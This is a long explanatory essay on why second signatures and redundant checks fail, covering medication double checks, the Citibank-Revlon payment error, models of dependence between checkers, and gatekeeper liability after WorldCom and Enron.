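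Newer evidence supports keeping the two checks separate. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, put 198 people in pairs and had them look for misrouted trains for 32 minutes. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Interruptions made no measurable difference. In Dutch breast cancer screening, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) found that blind second readings of mammograms detected marginally more cancers but also produced slightly more false alarms.

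Blind checking has drawbacks. The second person has to do the work again from the beginning, and somebody must settle the disagreements. The first inspectors in the informed experiment also spent the most time on each image, perhaps because they knew a colleague would see their marks, although the difference from people working alone just missed statistical significance. As a compromise, the second person can write down an answer before seeing the first. This keeps the second judgement independent and still lets a colleague see the first person's work.

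The first checker may also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had people inspect circuit boards, some of them after a robot. Susan Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* gives the number of volunteers as 44. Gizmodo reported that those who believed a competent robot had already checked the boards spotted fewer defects.

### Double checks of medicines

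Hospitals have the longest record of routine double checks outside the laboratory. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) classifies checking procedures and separates independent checks from primed ones. In an independent check, two nurses each work out the drug and the dose without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse asks the other to confirm that a syringe holds 5 mg of morphine, so the second nurse knows what to expect before looking.

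*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) measured how often each kind of check occurs. Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose later compared the doses with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made 3,296 primed checks and only 36 independent ones (1 per cent). They made an incomplete check or none for the other 231 doses, so a manager who looked only at compliance would have thought the policy was working.

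The required checks had no clear association with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The check was optional for the remaining 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to make one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower in that group, but nurses may ask for a second opinion when they are already being careful, so the check itself may not have caused the difference. The 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independent checking reduces errors.

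Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. If that gain applied in the children's hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. This is only a rough guide because the figures come from different studies, but it shows why a hospital might prefer to double-check fewer drugs.

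Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and concluded that there was insufficient evidence of a benefit. They rated three of the studies as good quality. One of these linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link and the third measured only whether staff followed the policy. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

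The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. The evidence is compatible with this advice, because if nearly all the double checks in a study were primed, a poor result is weak evidence about independent ones. But the reply does not justify the common practice, in which hospitals require an independent check and get a primed one.

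Simulations show in more detail how a double check fails. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors arose before the double check, so it could have stopped them, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step and still passed it.

### Does a second signer deter corruption?

Companies often respond to a bribery scandal by requiring more signatures. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested this idea in a laboratory game in which players could earn more by accepting a bribe that harmed others. Requiring two people to decide led to more corrupt behaviour. This happened because arguments about profit dominated the messages team members sent each other and crowded out concern for the people who would be hurt.

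Other experimenters put the second person on the briber's side. That made no difference when the players met once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. So the results conflict, and it may matter both which side the second person is on and how long the relationship lasts.

*Partners in Crime* (Behnk, Hao and Reuben, 2017) isolated one possible cause by preventing the partners from talking. In the game, a sender knew which of ten options would pay everyone €10 and which would leave the receiver with €3 and could pay the sender more. The receiver knew only what a message revealed. The experimenters measured how much extra money senders wanted before they would point the receiver to the worse option. When two senders decided jointly, each would do it for less than a sender deciding alone. They also felt less guilty and found the choice more acceptable. The effect disappeared when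 the second sender shared the payoff but had no say in the decision.

These games are not a reason for a bank to let one person approve payments, because the second person in them could profit from the bad decision, whereas a payments checker normally gets nothing from a colleague's theft. A closer parallel is Ben Glisan at Enron, who signed for the company while holding a private stake alongside Andrew Fastow. A second signer helps against fraud only if the wrongdoer cannot easily share the proceeds with that person, so it makes sense to choose the signer from another department and to change the pairs from time to time.

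### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, three people approved a payment at Citibank that mistakenly sent almost $900 million of the bank's own money to outsiders. None of them was dishonest and, as far as the court record shows, none skipped a step. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in New York reconstructed the events in a 2021 opinion, and the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), repeats most of his account.

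Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. That August, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a new one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far. The bank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They then had to divert the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account", so that only the interest, about $7.8 million, would leave the bank.

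The bank required six eyes for such a payment:

1. The maker, who worked for the Indian contractor Wipro, entered the payment. Flexcube sent money to outside parties unless the user overrode that setting. According to the manual, the user had to enter the wash account in three separate fields. The maker filled in only the field labelled "principal".
2. The checker, a Wipro team manager, reviewed the entry. He also believed that one field was enough, so the entry looked correct to him.
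3. The approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, shared this belief. He replied that the payment looked good and that "Principal is going to wash."

Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount. Everyone expected the interest to go out, so the warning seemed to describe the payment they intended. Citibank discovered the mistake the next day.

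A blind check would probably not have prevented this. All three people misunderstood the software in the same way, so a checker who entered the payment himself without seeing the first version would have filled in the same single field, and the two versions would have matched. They needed a different kind of evidence, such as the money for the interest, which Revlon had sent Citibank at 4.54 that afternoon. Anyone who compared that sum with the total about to leave the bank would have seen that the total was more than a hundred times larger.

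A later mistake at the same bank shows the value of such a comparison. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Fortune, 2025). The employee who handled the payment and the official who checked it before processing both looked at the instruction and missed the error. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after it posted by noticing a problem in the bank's account balances, which reflected the result of the payment.

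The Revlon money was harder to recover. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others kept more than $500 million. In February 2021 Judge Furman ruled that they could keep it. New York law sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt, and he found that the lenders had reasonably believed the money was an early repayment. The recipients would not expect a bank like Citibank to send such a sum by accident, so they could treat its controls as a reason not to ask questions.

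The Second Circuit set the judgment aside in September 2022. It held that the lenders had notice of a mistake and were not yet entitled to the money. The loan was not due for another three years, Revlon seemed deeply insolvent, and shares in the loan were trading at 20 to 30 per cent of face value. Revlon also had to give notice before repaying early, and the lenders had received none. The case returned to the district court, and in December 2022 Citibank settled with all ten remaining holdouts, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

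### How a sign-off decays, and how to notice

Most second signatures fail less dramatically than Citibank's. They start as real checks and gradually become less effective. An organisation can watch for this with figures it mostly already has.

| How the check decays | Measurable sign | Remedy | Support for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many items to examine | Time per item falls, or approvals arrive in batches | Reserve second signatures for the riskiest items | Advice; observations of nurses fit it |
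| Deference to seniority | Checkers refuse senior colleagues' requests less often than junior ones' | Hide the requester's name, or let the junior person judge first | Advice |
| Approving carries no cost | Nobody tells approvers about errors found later | Regular feedback to each checker | Laboratory experiments |
| No record of refusals | The log shows no refusals, although staff remember correcting items | Record every returned item and the reason | Advice |
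| The earlier signature is visible | Checkers catch fewer errors in informed checks than in blind ones | Make at least a sample of checks blind | Experiments, with mixed results |

Time per item is the easiest figure to collect. Someone who approves 300 payments in an hour has spent an average of 12 seconds on each and cannot have opened many contracts. Slow approvals are weak evidence of careful checking, because the form may have been left open while the approver was away. Fast checking is not always worse, though. In the 2024 image experiment, the second inspectors were faster than the first but did not find significantly fewer targets.

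The 2026 review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons why hospital nurses skip or shorten checks. It also warns that a completed form does not show that a real check took place. In *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, the safety consultancy Human Reliability describes an extreme case that some nurses called a "goldfish check", in which a colleague glanced at a bag of saline from a distance and could confirm only that it had no goldfish in it.

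Deference is harder to measure, because senior people may make fewer mistakes. If checkers refuse senior people less often, that is a reason to look again at some of the senior requests, but it doesn't prove that the checkers are timid. Interviews with hospital staff have found that a second checker may defer to authority and feel less responsible for the result. At Citibank the most senior person came last, which brings a different risk, because the people before him could rely on his experience and he could assume they had dealt with the details.

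A refusal rate means little without an estimate of what it should be. Suppose a checker sees 4,000 payments a year and 1 in 200 contains an error. About 20 payments would then be wrong, and a checker who catches 70 per cent of errors would send back about 14. If the log shows no refusals all year, either the people who prepare the payments make far fewer errors than assumed or the checker is not checking, and the log alone is not enough to establish which.

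An organisation can test a checker by planting a known error in the work and recording whether the checker stops it. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds pictures of fictitious weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. People often overlook things they rarely find, so regularly showing screeners fake weapons may also keep them alert to real ones. Cymek suggests using fake targets in a similar way in other visual inspections, though her own experiments did not test this.

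Hospitals have tried planting errors in simulations. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff worked through a scenario with eight planted errors and hazards, and typically found or avoided six. Only 55 per cent noticed a documented allergy. They did much worse on double checks, performing a median of one step out of seven. A hospital might have missed this problem if it had looked only at how many errors and hazards staff found or avoided.

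Estimating the catch rate takes a reasonable number of planted mistakes. If a checker stops 14 out of 20, the best estimate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 46 and 88 per cent. The planted mistakes also have to resemble real ones and arrive unannounced, and somebody must be able to stop any that get through before they do harm. Even then, the test mainly measures attention. A checker who spots every planted typing error may still sign a dubious contract because the chief executive is waiting for it.

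Human Reliability recommends changing the form. A checker can write down the pressure shown on a gauge instead of initialling a box, or copy the identification number from each drum before anyone empties it. Both are difficult to do without looking. The consultancy also advises separating checks in time and place. It describes a site where staff kept adding checkers to an error-prone task until there were seven, all checking together, so each could assume that one of the others was doing it properly.

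These remedies come from practice, not trials, and none of them corrects a belief that everybody shares. To correct such a belief, somebody has to compare what the system did with what people expected. Citibank could have run a small payment through a test copy of Flexcube with only the "principal" field filled in, which would have shown the principal leaving the bank.

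## Estimating how much another checker adds

When a bad payment gets past two signatures, people usually ask for a third. The extra signature is worth adding only if it stops mistakes that the others miss. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often that happens and shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions that people rarely state. The figures below are invented unless a source is named.

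### Three independent checkers

Suppose an auditor, a bank and a rating agency examine the same companies, and each misses 20 per cent of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, the bank misses 20 per cent of the frauds that the auditor missed, and the agency misses 20 per cent of those the bank also missed. All three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of frauds. Out of 1,000 frauds, the auditor catches 800, the bank another 160 and the agency another 32, so 8 get through.

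Engineers do the same calculation for backup parts. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with separate brake circuits, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. Two circuits would both fail 1 time in 100, and three would all fail 1 time in 1,000.

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that the bank is no more likely to miss a fraud when the auditor has missed it. But some frauds are harder for every checker to spot. Suppose each of three checkers misses 5 per cent of the easier half and 35 per cent of the harder half. Each still misses 20 per cent on average, but all three miss about 2.2 per cent, nearly three times the 0.8 per cent expected if they were independent, even though no checker has copied another or skipped any work.

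### When all three use the same document

Now suppose that in 10 per cent of frauds the fraudster forges a document that all three checkers use, and none of them can recognise the forgery. Those frauds always get through. The earlier calculation still holds for the other 90 per cent, so the checkers together miss about 10.7 per cent of all frauds (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008). Hiring ten more checkers who read the same document cannot bring this below 10 per cent. The papers for Wirecard's trust accounts were a shared source of this kind.

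A checker's own record does not show whether it makes the same mistakes as the others. Suppose there are two groups of three checkers, and every checker misses 20 per cent of frauds. In the first group the mistakes are independent, so all three checkers miss the same fraud only 0.8 per cent of the time. In the second, half of each checker's misses come from the shared document and are therefore common to all three, so the group misses 10.1 per cent of frauds.

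Switching one checker to a different source helps much more than adding another checker that reads the same one. If the rating agency stops using the shared document and gets its evidence first-hand, but still misses 20 per cent of frauds of every kind, the three checkers together miss 2.7 per cent of frauds instead of 10.7 per cent. Even if the agency misses half of all frauds after the change, the three together miss only 6.8 per cent.

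The 10 per cent figure can also change, because fraudsters choose their methods. Once they know that everyone relies on a trustee's letter, they have good reason to forge one. If half of all frauds use the forgery, the three checkers miss just over half of all frauds.

### When each checker does less

The calculation so far assumes that checkers work as hard alongside others as they do alone. Suppose instead that each of the three trusts the others and so misses 60 per cent of frauds. Together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6 per cent. One careful checker who misses 20 per cent does slightly better and costs less.

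A rise from 20 to 60 per cent is steeper than the one in the control-room experiment by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, where having a partner raised the share of decisions that people did not fully check from 22 to 41 per cent. Three checkers who each independently miss 41 per cent would together miss about 7 per cent. That is still far less than one careful checker would miss, though well above 0.8 per cent.

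### Why a party might skip the check altogether

Checkers may also have a financial reason to leave the work to others. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which one volunteer can provide something everyone needs, but everyone would prefer somebody else to volunteer. He connected it with the "diffusion of responsibility" that Darley and Latané described among bystanders in 1968.

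To apply the game to checking, suppose that each of *n* parties can make a check that costs *k* and always finds the problem. If nobody checks, each party has an expected loss of *L*, which takes into account that most companies are honest. For example, if a check costs €10,000 and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fraud that would cost each party €100 million, then *L* is €100,000 and *k*/*L* is 0.1.

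A sole checker compares €10,000 with €100,000 and checks. When there are several parties, each should check if it expects nobody else to, but saves money by skipping the check if it expects someone else to do it.

Suppose every party skips with the same probability *q*. A party that checks pays *k*. A party that skips loses *L* only if all the others skip too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1). In equilibrium the two choices must cost the same, because otherwise everyone would switch to the cheaper one:

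*k* = *L* × *q*^(*n*−1), so *q* = (*k*/*L*)^(1/(*n*−1))

Diekmann (1993) gives the same formula in different letters. The matter goes unchecked when all *n* parties skip, which has probability *q*^*n* = (*k*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

| Parties, with *k*/*L* = 0.1 | Chance that a given party skips | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |

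As the number of parties grows, the chance that nobody checks approaches 10 per cent. Each party's expected cost is still €10,000, whether it checks or skips, so ten parties bear €100,000 between them. If they agreed that one of them would check, they would spend only €10,000 in total and always find the problem. Any such agreement is an equilibrium, whichever party volunteers, but Diekmann notes that players usually cannot reach one without coordination.

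Penalising each party for its own omission makes it less likely that nobody checks. Suppose a regulator inspects 1 file in 20 and fines any party that skipped its check €100,000, whatever the others did. The expected fine for skipping is then €5,000, half the cost of checking. With ten parties, the chance that nobody checks falls from 7.7 to 3.6 per cent. If the fine is above €200,000, the expected fine exceeds the cost of checking and every party checks. Doubling each party's loss after a collapse would also reduce the chance that nobody checks to 3.6 per cent. But no increase in that loss can reduce the chance to zero, because each party can still hope that somebody else has checked.

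The game simplifies by assuming that checks never fail, that all parties lose the same amount, and that they decide once, at the same time. In practice, an auditor and a bank deal with each other for years and can ask what the other has done. The assumption that *L* exceeds *k* matters more than these simplifications. If most of the damage from a fraud falls on other people, even a sole checker may lose less from it than a check would cost.

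### How careful to be

Most checkers can choose a level of care between a perfect check and none. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team whose members each make this choice and all suffer a penalty if an error gets past the whole team. In the model, each member always becomes less careful as the team grows, but whether the team as a whole gets worse at catching errors depends on how quickly the burden of extra care rises.

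Two examples that fit Cheng's model show how the benefit of adding checkers depends on the work needed to miss fewer errors. Suppose a checker working alone would do enough work to miss only 20 per cent of errors. If halving a checker's miss rate always takes the same amount of extra work, a team of three also misses 20 per cent, because each member slackens until they miss about 58 per cent. If each further halving takes twice as much work as the one before, the team misses about 9 per cent.

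The second assumption seems closer to real checking, where the obvious errors are quick to find and the last few take days. Under that assumption, an extra checker helps, but far less than if the checkers were independent. Cheng's model is not based on data, so it cannot show how quickly errors get harder to find in an audit firm or a bank.

### Dependence levels from nuclear power

Analysts of nuclear power plants have long needed to estimate the chance that one person's mistake gets past another. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) offers a simple method for cases without data. An analyst estimates how often the second person would fail alone, then raises that figure part of the way towards 100%, according to one of five levels of dependence between the two people.

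For two checkers who each miss 20 per cent of errors alone, the method gives these results:

| Dependence | Distance towards certain failure | Second checker misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 4% |
| Low | 5% | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 15% | 32% | 6.4% |
| High | 50% | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 20% |

At high dependence, for example, the second checker's miss rate rises halfway from 20 to 100 per cent, to 60 per cent. Together, the two checkers then miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent of errors.

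The choice of dependence level matters most when errors are rare. If two people each fail 3 times in 1,000, independence implies that both fail about 9 times in a million. Swain and Guttmann call this "unbelievably low" for most human actions. Even low dependence raises the joint rate to about 16 in 100,000, nearly 18 times as high. Readers should therefore be suspicious of the assumptions behind a very small joint error rate.

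Their guidance for choosing a level is mostly common sense. Dependence is stronger when two actions are close together in time or place, and when the people performing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should choose the higher one.

They illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. A firm that prepares the return cannot notice believable but false expenses in the client's records, so for that error it is completely dependent on the client. If the client also prepares a return separately, the two sets of sums are independent. If a client working alone adds up a column and immediately adds it again in the same way, the two attempts are highly dependent, but adding it from bottom to top the second time makes the dependence low. Someone who misreads an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it again the next day.

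The same two checkers can therefore be independent for one kind of error and completely dependent for another, so it makes sense to estimate their dependence separately for arithmetic errors, forgery and mistaken assumptions.

Swain and Guttmann did not measure these percentages but chose them because they gave believable answers for power plants, and wrote, "we hope that others will verify our speculations." They also had routine work by cooperative staff in mind, not deliberate deception. In later guidance, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, asks analysts to work out how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. This takes more effort, but it gives analysts a reason for the number they choose.

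### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure. An added guard might introduce a fault that disables the whole system. Guards might also become less careful because they trust one another, or managers might take more risks because they feel protected.

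Sagan illustrated the added fault with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street reprints. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures are of this kind. If each engine fails on 1 flight in 100, a one-engine plane crashes on 1 per cent of flights, a two-engine plane on 0.8 per cent and a three-engine plane on 1.2 per cent.

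For guards, the equivalent is an insider who helps the attackers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. An extra checker of a company can do similar harm if its apparent approval persuades others to stop checking. BaFin's ban on bets against Wirecard may have had this effect.

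To illustrate slackening, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much depends on this choice by having each added guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. Combining the guards as if they acted independently gives these results for the whole force:

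| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the best number of guards is two, and six are useless. Bunn considered this implausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently think more than a handful of guards is useful. He also pointed out that guards may be more effective in larger numbers. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt outgunned, and a stronger force might persuade them to stay. But Bunn had no data for his curves either, and neither set of numbers justifies hiring or dismissing guards.

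Sagan uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as an example of managers taking more risks. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in the booster rocket, the second as a backup for the first. Four senior managers at the manufacturer, Thiokol, supported delaying the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup ring, but the cold had made both rings less resilient. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch, or on engineers' growing habit of accepting small departures from the design. Still, a bank takes the same kind of risk as those managers when it makes a larger loan because two other parties have approved the accounts.

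In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) objected that an earlier article in the same journal had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguished failures that one component causes in another from failures with a common outside cause. The remedies for the two kinds differ. If a forged letter deceives several checkers, they need another source of evidence. If a bank checks less carefully because it has seen a clean audit opinion, it may help to have the bank check without seeing the opinion.

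Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. In the simulation, insiders made security fall as the guard force grew. Slackening also wasted effort and made the fall worse. Overconfidence alone did not make security fall. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and do not measure how strong each effect is at a real site.

### Different skills and deterrence

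Assuming that checkers miss frauds independently can also be too pessimistic, because checkers with different skills may catch different faults. Suppose half of all frauds involve invented sales and half involve missing cash. A sales expert misses 10 per cent of the sales frauds and 90 per cent of the cash frauds, and a cash expert does the reverse. Each misses half of all frauds, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 25 per cent. But multiplying their miss rates for each kind of fraud separately gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent. This is a reason to add a forensic specialist to a team of accountants rather than another accountant with the same training.

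Extra checks may also deter people from trying. If 100 frauds a year face checks that miss 20 per cent, 20 succeed. If a new layer catches nothing but deters 30 of those attempts, 70 remain and 14 succeed. But deterrence depends on what potential fraudsters believe, and insiders often know which checks are real. Tricolor's founder allegedly knew exactly which request from an auditor would cause trouble. A check that only looks thorough will probably deter outsiders and newcomers more than executives who have watched it for years.

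### What an organisation can measure

The cost of a check is easy to calculate from fees and working hours. The sources are nearly as easy to identify, because each checker can list the evidence it uses and who supplied it. Planting errors is a way to measure each checker's miss rate, at least for ordinary mistakes.

Giving all the checkers the same planted errors also measures their dependence directly. Swain and Guttmann recommend using actual data like this instead of their own levels wherever it exists. If three independent checkers each miss 20 per cent of 100 planted errors, about one error should get past all three. If eleven do, the checkers probably share a source or a blind spot, or are relying on one another. The test will miss the main danger unless the planted errors include forgeries of the shared documents.

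Reduced effort is harder to measure outside a laboratory. An organisation could tell some checkers that they are the only ones and compare how much they catch with how much the others do. Bunn suggested using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, but guards know when these are happening and may be unusually alert. Identifying the cause after a real failure is even harder. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes NASA's Genesis probe, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspected that each reviewer had relied on the others. Another possible explanation is that they worked from the same drawings, and the number of reviewers does not help to decide between the two.

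The remaining inputs are mostly guesses. Nobody knows what share of future frauds will forge a particular document, and the record of past cases includes only discovered frauds. The loss *L* depends on the chance of fraud and on how much of the damage each party would bear. The strength of deterrence is probably the least certain input.

A rough guess is sometimes enough for a decision. In the example of three checkers who share a document, each misses 20 per cent of the frauds that don't forge it. The company can hire a fourth checker who reads the same document, or have one of the three get its evidence elsewhere. Changing the source is better if more than about 0.8 per cent of frauds forge the shared document. A manager who thinks the figure is between 2 and 20 per cent can therefore choose the new source without a more precise estimate.

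## Making each checker answerable: liability, penalties and reforms

A party that expects somebody else to check saves money by not checking. Penalizing it for failing to check can change that, but lawmakers first have to settle when a checker may rely on another's work and who pays if that work was wrong. A rule that allows reliance too easily lets every checker blame another, but banning reliance would force forty banks to each run their own audit.

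### When a checker may rely on another

Directors get the most lenient treatment. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, protects a director who relies in good faith on an expert, even if the director has not tested the expert's work. The protection applies only if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within the expert's competence.

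Auditors who use other auditors get less protection. Several firms often audit different parts of a group with subsidiaries in many countries. Under the international standard ISA 600, the group's auditor remains responsible for the whole opinion, whoever did the local work. American standards let the lead auditor divide the responsibility, but only if it states in the audit report that another firm audited a specified part of the business.

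Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 covers sales of new securities to the public. The company files a registration statement, which describes the business and includes its accounts. Banks known as underwriters typically buy the securities from the company and resell them to investors. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood, investors can sue the company, its directors, the underwriters and the auditor, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence. The others can escape by showing the following:

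| Part of the registration statement | Defendant | What the defendant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Unaudited parts | Director or underwriter | A reasonable investigation, and reasonable grounds to believe the text was true |
| Audited accounts | Director or underwriter | No reasonable grounds to believe they were false |
| Audited accounts | Auditor | A reasonable investigation, and reasonable grounds to believe they were true |

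Section 11 therefore makes the auditor responsible for investigating the audited accounts and lets the others rely on the result. They must still investigate the rest of the document. In the *BarChris* case of 1968, a federal judge in New York held that underwriters could not meet this duty by questioning management and accepting the answers.

### WorldCom and the limits of reliance

WorldCom, an American telephone company, sold about $5 billion of bonds in May 2000 and nearly $12 billion a year later. Citigroup's investment bank and J.P. Morgan led the sales, and Andersen had audited the annual accounts. WorldCom's largest expense was the fees it paid other companies to carry calls over their networks. It hid billions of dollars of these fees, partly by recording them as investments. For example, if a company spends $800 million on such fees in one quarter and records them correctly, the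 fees reduce that quarter's profit by $800 million. If it instead records them as an asset that loses its value evenly over 20 years, they reduce that quarter's profit by only $10 million.

WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. When investors sued the underwriters, the banks argued that they had a right to rely on Andersen's clean audit opinions. Judge Denise Cote rejected much of this argument in December 2004. She agreed that underwriters need not repeat an audit, but held that they could not rely on it blindly. If a red flag would lead a reasonable person to question the audited figures, underwriters can no longer rely on the audit and must investigate.

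The investors' main example was that WorldCom reported network fees of about 43 per cent of revenue, against about 47 per cent at AT&T and 53 per cent at Sprint. The banks replied that these figures were public and that nobody had taken them as a sign of fraud. Cote left it to a jury to decide whether the difference was a red flag.

Andersen had given the underwriters "comfort letters" on WorldCom's unaudited quarterly figures. In such a letter, an auditor reports on a limited review. Cote also held that a comfort letter does not turn unaudited figures into audited ones, so the banks had to investigate those figures themselves.

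No jury decided the question about the network fees, because the banks settled. Citigroup had agreed to pay about $2.6 billion before the ruling, and J.P. Morgan paid $2 billion in March 2005. Investors recovered more than $6 billion in all.

Under the ruling, an underwriter has no general duty to investigate audited accounts, so one that looks less closely may come across fewer red flags. The duty to investigate the rest of the document limits this problem, since a bank that studies the business properly will probably notice odd costs. But banks can reasonably worry that a court, with hindsight, will treat every unusual ratio as a red flag.

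### Strict, fault-based and shared liability

Section 11 excuses a careful gatekeeper. John Coffee proposed a stricter rule in *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform* (2004). An auditor would pay for a client's fraud even if it had been careful, but only up to a multiple of its recent fees from that client. A court would not have to reconstruct the audit, and the auditor would have a reason to do any extra work that cost less than the expected liability it removed. The cap would keep one bad client from destroying the firm. Frank Partnoy, another law professor, preferred to have the auditor agree in advance to bear a percentage of the client's liability, above a minimum set by law.

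Assaf Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) explains how strict liability can drive out honest clients. Suppose an auditor has 100 similar clients, two of which are frauds that will each cost it €50 million, and it cannot tell which two. To cover these losses, it must charge every client an extra €1 million. Some honest companies will decide that a stock exchange listing is not worth the higher fee. If half of the 98 honest clients leave, the remaining 51 companies must each pay nearly €2 million extra, and more will leave. The two frauds will probably stay, because they gain most from a clean opinion. Strict liability works better when the gatekeeper can identify risky clients and charge them more. Under a fault-based rule, a careful auditor does not pay for frauds it could not have found, so it need not charge honest clients for them.

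Most of this theory considers one gatekeeper at a time. Andrew Tuch objected in *Multiple Gatekeepers* (2010) that large transactions usually involve several, and that each one's incentives depend on what the others do. Suppose any one of three gatekeepers could spend €300,000 on a check that prevents an expected loss of €600,000. If they must share any loss equally, each saves only €200,000 by checking, so nobody does. If the law assigns the check to one of them and makes it bear the whole loss for skipping it, that gatekeeper will check. This favours fault-based liability, but only where it is clear beforehand whose job each check is. At Enron, nobody had been assigned to check whether the LJM prices were fair.

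A court can also make each wrongdoer liable for the full loss, so that victims can collect from the others if the main culprit is bankrupt. But what each one pays may then have little to do with how much it was to blame. Enron's investors recovered about $7.2 billion, mostly from Citigroup, J.P. Morgan and the Canadian bank CIBC, which settled in 2005. In 2007 an appeals court ruled that banks accused of helping Enron had owed its shareholders no duty to disclose the truth, and the banks that had not settled largely avoided paying.

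Heavy liability can also make gatekeepers withdraw. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act exposed rating agencies to Section 11 if an offering document quoted their ratings. The agencies refused to let their ratings be quoted. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for some bonds backed by loans, so the market for those bonds stalled. Within days the SEC said it would not enforce the requirement, and later extended this relief indefinitely.

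Gatekeepers who stay may become defensive. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings*, found that agencies gave companies' bonds lower ratings after the act and issued more false warnings, while investors learned less from their downgrades. Other things changed after the financial crisis, so the act may not be the only cause. But an agency that fears being sued over ratings that are too high can protect itself by rating every company lower, which costs less than investigating.

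### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after WorldCom admitted its false accounts. Several of its provisions match failures at Enron closely.

| Gap at Enron | Reform | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Skilling said he was not required to approve the LJM deals | The chief executive and finance chief must certify every annual and quarterly report | A criminal case requires proof that they knew it was false |
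| Controls on the deals existed mainly on paper | Management must assess its controls over the accounts every year, and the auditor must give an opinion on them | Smaller companies do not need the auditor's opinion |
| Andersen earned more from other work than from the audit | Auditors may not do most kinds of consulting, or internal auditing, for audit clients | The client still pays for the audit |
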